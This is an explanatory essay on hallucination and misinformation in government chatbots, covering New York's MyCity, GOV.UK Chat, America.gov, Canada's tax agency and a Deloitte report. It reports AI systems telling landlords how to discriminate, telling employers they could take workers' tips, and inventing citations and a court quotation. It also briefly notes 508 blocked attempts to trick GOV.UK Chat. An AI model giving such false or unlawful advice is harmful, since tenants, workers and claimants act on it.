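The first person to read a live chatbot's answer is usually the person who asked the question because they didn't know the answer. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade in which someone searches for the cost of setting up a charity and Google's AI summary gives an online fee of £13. The official fee for incorporating a company online had been £100 since February 2026, but someone who had never paid it would see nothing wrong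 with the £13 figure.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023, and the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips.

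New York City officials knew that a chatbot could misinform the public. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, on an airline whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds: "That can't happen to government." The city's chatbot was still online in April 2024, after the journalists had published their results.

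Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and soon cited the chatbot as an example of his predecessor's waste. He put its cost at $500,000 and called it "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city planned to shut it down but had not set a date, and that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. VICE later described it as discontinued. The city had spent $100 million on the wider MyCity system of online services, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found to be poorly managed.

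The journalists found the unlawful advice by asking ordinary questions about tips and tenants. City lawyers could have written a few hundred such questions before launch and checked the answers. The city kept the chatbot for more than a year and a half after outsiders showed that it gave illegal advice. The mayor said he would close it when he was explaining a budget gap.

### Answering only from official pages

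GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot on the British government's app, uses several of the standard defences against hallucination. Its main one is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents before it writes an answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The software splits official guidance pages into sections and keeps their headings.
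2. When someone asks a question, it finds the sections closest in meaning, even if the wording is different.
3. It reorders them to favour current and authoritative pages.
4. A language model receives these sections, with instructions to answer only from them and to cite them.

The team tested the chatbot in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team gave all app users access, and the chatbot officially launched on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reported 563,000 registered users, though each had to opt in to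 use the chatbot. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental.

For the second pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions. If the 90% accuracy figure comes from that review, its margin of error is less than two percentage points either way. The definition of accuracy matters more, because assessors passed an answer only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the failures answered part of a question correctly, so the 10% of answers rated inaccurate may not all have contained a false statement. The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence, because the 73% of app users who found the chatbot useful seem to come from a survey with 45 responses. Users are also poor judges of accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more satisfied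 with an AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

An average across all topics can hide weak ones. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity-sector group, asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions and found lower accuracy than the official figure, though its sample was small. The group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three answers. The chatbot was right about whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. It wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, when the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they didn't need to repay their winter fuel payment. That depends on total income, and a further £3,000 from savings or rent could take them past the £35,000 threshold. The answer mentioned the threshold later, but the person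 might have stopped reading after "No".

Official pages can lack the details needed to answer a question. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that GOV.UK Chat draws on general guidance and leaves out the tax authority's detailed manuals. The software can also find the wrong page. In the invented office, the chatbot might retrieve a page that gives people six weeks to dispute a decision, and repeat that deadline to a tenant who asked about payslips. She would then see an answer that was wrong for her beside a link to a real official page.

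The American government launched a similar chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, quotes the chatbot's promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. If one of those agencies publishes something false and the chatbot repeats it accurately, the chatbot has not hallucinated, but the reader is still misinformed. A public body therefore has to check both that answers match their sources and that the sources are correct.

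### Refusing to answer

A chatbot can avoid some errors by declining to answer when it lacks a good source, but language models seldom do this on their own. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains 22,066 questions based on GOV.UK pages and reports how 11 models performed on some of them. In the main test, no model refused more than 1.4% of the questions.

The researchers split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the facts in an expected answer. If *P* is the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports and *R* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts (up to a maximum of 1), the score is:

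2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the expected answer has six facts and the model makes ten claims, six of them supported, then *P* is 0.6, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.75. The other four claims might be true, since the researchers checked them only against the expected answer. The score is therefore not the share of answers that are correct.

The models' average scores ranged from about 0.75 to 0.87, though these levels may be out of date because newer models have since appeared. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, so most of its answers were close to perfect while a minority were very poor. Staff who usually get good answers have little reason to suspect the occasional poor one.

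GOV.UK Chat sorts questions in a separate step before answering them. It can ask what the person means, decline requests for advice, or give a partial answer when the official guidance doesn't cover everything. It answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, then out of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Refusing more often would reduce the number of inaccurate answers but would also send people with answerable questions to the telephone.

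Public bodies can also use refusals to avoid answers they dislike. On the day America.gov launched, Associated Press reporters asked it about the 2020 election, and it correctly replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result. While President Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions", according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). This kind of change would be easier to notice if public bodies published a list of the subjects their chatbots refuse, with reasons.

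### Automatic checks

Software can also check a draft answer before the user sees it. GOV.UK Chat has one layer that blocks inappropriate questions and another that validates the answers. During the pilots, these safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into saying something harmful. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong deadline, are harder to block because they look much like correct answers.

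An automatic check makes mistakes too. Suppose 500 of 10,000 draft answers are wrong, and the check blocks 70% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct ones. It blocks 350 wrong answers and lets 150 through, which cuts the error rate from 5% of all drafts to 1.6% of the answers that get through. It also blocks 285 correct answers. That is probably a good trade for questions about rent deadlines, but it may not be for questions about opening hours.

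The check works less well if it is prone to the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both use the same wrong page, the answer will match that page and the check will miss the error. A simple separate rule can be more useful here. The invented office could store its deadlines in a short table and block any answer whose date doesn't match the table.

### Handing over to a person

GOV.UK Chat can't yet transfer people to an official, though its developers hope to add this. Some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. A transfer would help people like them, who know they need a person. It wouldn't have helped the tenant who was given the six-week answer, because she thought her question was settled.

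A human alternative would also help only if the official gave a better answer. Canada's auditor general tested this in 2025 by having staff telephone the Canada Revenue Agency with questions about taxes and benefits. The resulting report, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), gives results from 167 test calls, all with general questions, and from a separate sample of 153 recordings of real calls.

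| | Individual tax | Benefits | Business tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test calls, accurate | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Test calls, complete | 17% | 33% | 31% |
| Recorded calls, general questions, accurate | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account, accurate | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The auditors also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Charlie had been online since February 2020 and had cost more than C$18 million, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The chatbot followed fixed rules and did not generate text, so its errors were not hallucinations.

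Six questions are far too few to rank the chatbots. With two right out of six, Charlie's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. The 17% figure for agents is more reliable but still imprecise. The average call times suggest about 50 test calls in each area, which would put the true figure between about 9% and 30%. The auditors also asked at most five questions during their calls, and if they kept to the same few, one hard question could have lowered the result a lot. The recorded calls show better results on general questions, but only about a fifth of calls were general, or roughly ten in each area.

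Even with these doubts, the audit is strong evidence against assuming that a person will know the answer. It also shows that staff are most useful for questions about a caller's own case. Agents were right more than nine times in ten when they could open the caller's tax or benefits account, which Charlie couldn't do. Using a chatbot for general rules and quickly transferring questions about a person's own case to staff would fit these results, provided that the chatbot and the staff each passed their own tests.

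The agency had given its agents little reason to be accurate. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45%. In 2024–25, callers also waited 31 minutes on average, and the agency diverted 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering an agent.

The Canada Revenue Agency said it would extend a generative chatbot to more topics. In CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), AI experts called this risky while the agency's own staff were struggling to give accurate answers. Their warning makes sense, because an agency needs people who know the right answers, both to test a chatbot and to take over when it fails.

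### Checking a sample afterwards

Staff can't read every answer from a busy chatbot, but they can check a random sample. If a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month and 2% are wrong, it gives 2,000 wrong answers a month.

| | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole month | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Random 1% sample | 1,000 | About 20 |
| Outside the sample | 99,000 | About 1,980 |

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month and staff check a random sample of 1,000. If they find 20 errors, they can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between 1.3% and 3.1%, which is enough to decide whether the chatbot is getting worse or whether it should stay online. At ten minutes an answer, the work takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. But even if the office contacts all 20 people who got a wrong answer, about 1,980 others still have one. Checking every answer would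 take about 100 full-time reviewers.

The office can repair more of the harm by checking whether each error it finds also appears in other answers. If one answer in the sample wrongly gave tenants six weeks to send payslips, staff could search the logs for every answer about payslips and write to everyone who received the wrong deadline. To do this, the office must keep the logs and have a way to contact users. GOV.UK Chat users sign in with an account linked to an email address, so the government should technically be able to send them corrections, although it would have to protect their privacy when matching questions to names.

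Staff could also sample risky subjects more heavily. Suppose 10,000 of the month's answers are about deadlines or money and contain half of the 2,000 errors. A sample of 1,000 from that group would find about 100 errors instead of 20. This sample would not give the error rate for the whole service, so the office would still need a smaller random sample.

This calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every error. If they miss four in ten, they will find 12 errors instead of 20 and report a rate of 1.2%. The Canadian audit suggests even trained reviewers can miss errors. The tax agency's quality staff rated every business-tax call in one sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged only half of those calls complete. In another case, an evaluator checked one of an agent's answers and passed the whole call, although the other answers were wrong.

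The agency spent over 130,000 hours reviewing more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25, almost an hour per call. Only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training followed. The auditors found that when reviewers identified wrong information, nobody corrected it with the caller.

### Asking the user to check

Most public bodies also put a warning under the chat. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings are among the easiest measures to add and have the weakest and most mixed effects. In a trial with medical students, for example, the warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not affect whether they took its diagnostic advice.

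Links to sources work better because they make checking easier. Explanations, like scores, can make people trust wrong answers more. People made better use of AI when they knew where it tended to fail, so the invented office could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "This tool sometimes gives the wrong deadline. Use the date on your letter."

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on looking up information, people who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when its first answer was wrong, as were people who considered themselves familiar with the subject. Confident claimants may therefore need the prompt as much as nervous ones.

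People can also reach the wrong answer when the model they use is accurate. In a study of 1,298 people that Blanchard and colleagues describe, language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources. A claimant may, for example, mention only a pension and leave out the fact that matters. Public bodies that test chatbots with complete, well-written questions will miss this problem, so they should also watch real people use the chatbots.

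### Documents that someone was supposed to check

Several people normally handle a report or letter before it takes effect, so there are more chances to catch an error. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The department published the report on 4 July 2025. It cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

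Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Accounting Times reports that he noticed more than a dozen fabricated items under his colleagues' names. He alerted journalists, and in early October the department published a corrected version. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$440,000 contract, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*. Rudge called the firm's conduct "very unethical" (Patrick, *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*).

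Rudge had an advantage over most readers because he knew the people whose work the report supposedly cited. An official who didn't know them would have seen plausible titles by real academics. But a clerk with no expertise could have found these errors by searching for the 15 suspicious references, which would have taken half an hour at two minutes each. Software can do the same search, although a person still has to check that each real paper supports the claim it is cited for.

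Lawyers have a professional duty to make such checks, and they miss errors too. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that had collected 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. The database includes only cases where somebody noticed the hallucination, so it can't show how often lawyers catch a false citation before filing it.

There is little direct evidence on officials who check AI-written drafts. The Los Angeles caseworkers who followed wrong suggestions were answering multiple-choice questions, not editing letters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's suggestions on difficult questions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but not nearly well enough to act as a safeguard. The study used questions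 on which the AI had low confidence, so these rates may not apply to routine letters.

How a tool presents its work can make checking easier. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people checked facts with different kinds of AI help. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict. Seeing only the evidence it had found helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In the invented office, the drafting tool could first show the caseworker the relevant payslips and dates. It could then link each sentence of the letter to the document that supports it and mark any sentence without one, which would have made the claim about a change of job stand out.

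The office could add draft letters with planted errors to its seeded test cases. It should count false facts, wrong dates and missing conditions separately, because staff who catch 80% of wrong dates might catch only 20% of missing conditions.

### Who bears the loss?

A company may have to pay when someone relies on a wrong answer from its chatbot. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. New York's commissioner said of this case that it couldn't happen to government.

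People who rely on a government's wrong answer may have no remedy, because American courts have long been reluctant to bind the government to an employee's wrong advice. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for a benefit, and she left without filing the written application that the law required. The Supreme Court refused to award her the payments she had missed. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), it held that wrong advice can't entitle someone to public money that Congress has not authorised. Both claimants had relied on advice from employees, but a chatbot can give the same wrong advice to thousands of people within a week.

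The right to a hearing or an appeal rarely helps either, because it normally depends on a decision. If a chatbot tells a man that he doesn't qualify and he never applies, the office hasn't refused a claim, so he has no letter to appeal against and doesn't appear in the figures for refused claims.

A disclaimer can then become the main rule about responsibility. Like the terms people click to accept on a commercial website, it leaves the risk with the user. That is hard to justify when she can't choose another benefits office and the government has encouraged her to use the chatbot to reduce helpline calls. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group reminds GOV.UK Chat users that taxpayers remain responsible for following the tax rules.

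Chatbot answers shouldn't always be binding, because a hallucinated sentence shouldn't entitle someone to a pension for life when Parliament has set other conditions. But an office can still protect people who relied on a wrong answer by extending a deadline, cancelling a penalty or refunding a cost that the answer caused. British housing-benefit law already has a similar rule. An office generally can't reclaim money it overpaid through its own mistake, unless the claimant contributed to the mistake or could reasonably have noticed the overpayment.

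Compensation may cost a modest amount. If 5% of the 2,000 people with wrong answers each lost £200, it would come to £20,000 a month, or 20 pence for each of the 100,000 answers. These figures are invented, but a real office could estimate its own from the random sample. If the bill were too high, the office would have a reason to improve the chatbot or stop it answering questions about money.

Compensating users would still leave out some of the people harmed. When the MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take their workers' tips, the workers stood to lose money and might never have known that a chatbot was involved. They would have a claim against their employer, who could use the city's answer as an excuse.

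Anyone who wants a remedy also needs proof of what the chatbot wrote. The office could give each conversation a reference number and keep a copy, which would also protect the office against forged answers. Until public bodies do this, users have to keep their own records, and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises taking screenshots. The tenant who asked about her payslips would need a screenshot to prove that the office's own chatbot had given her six weeks.
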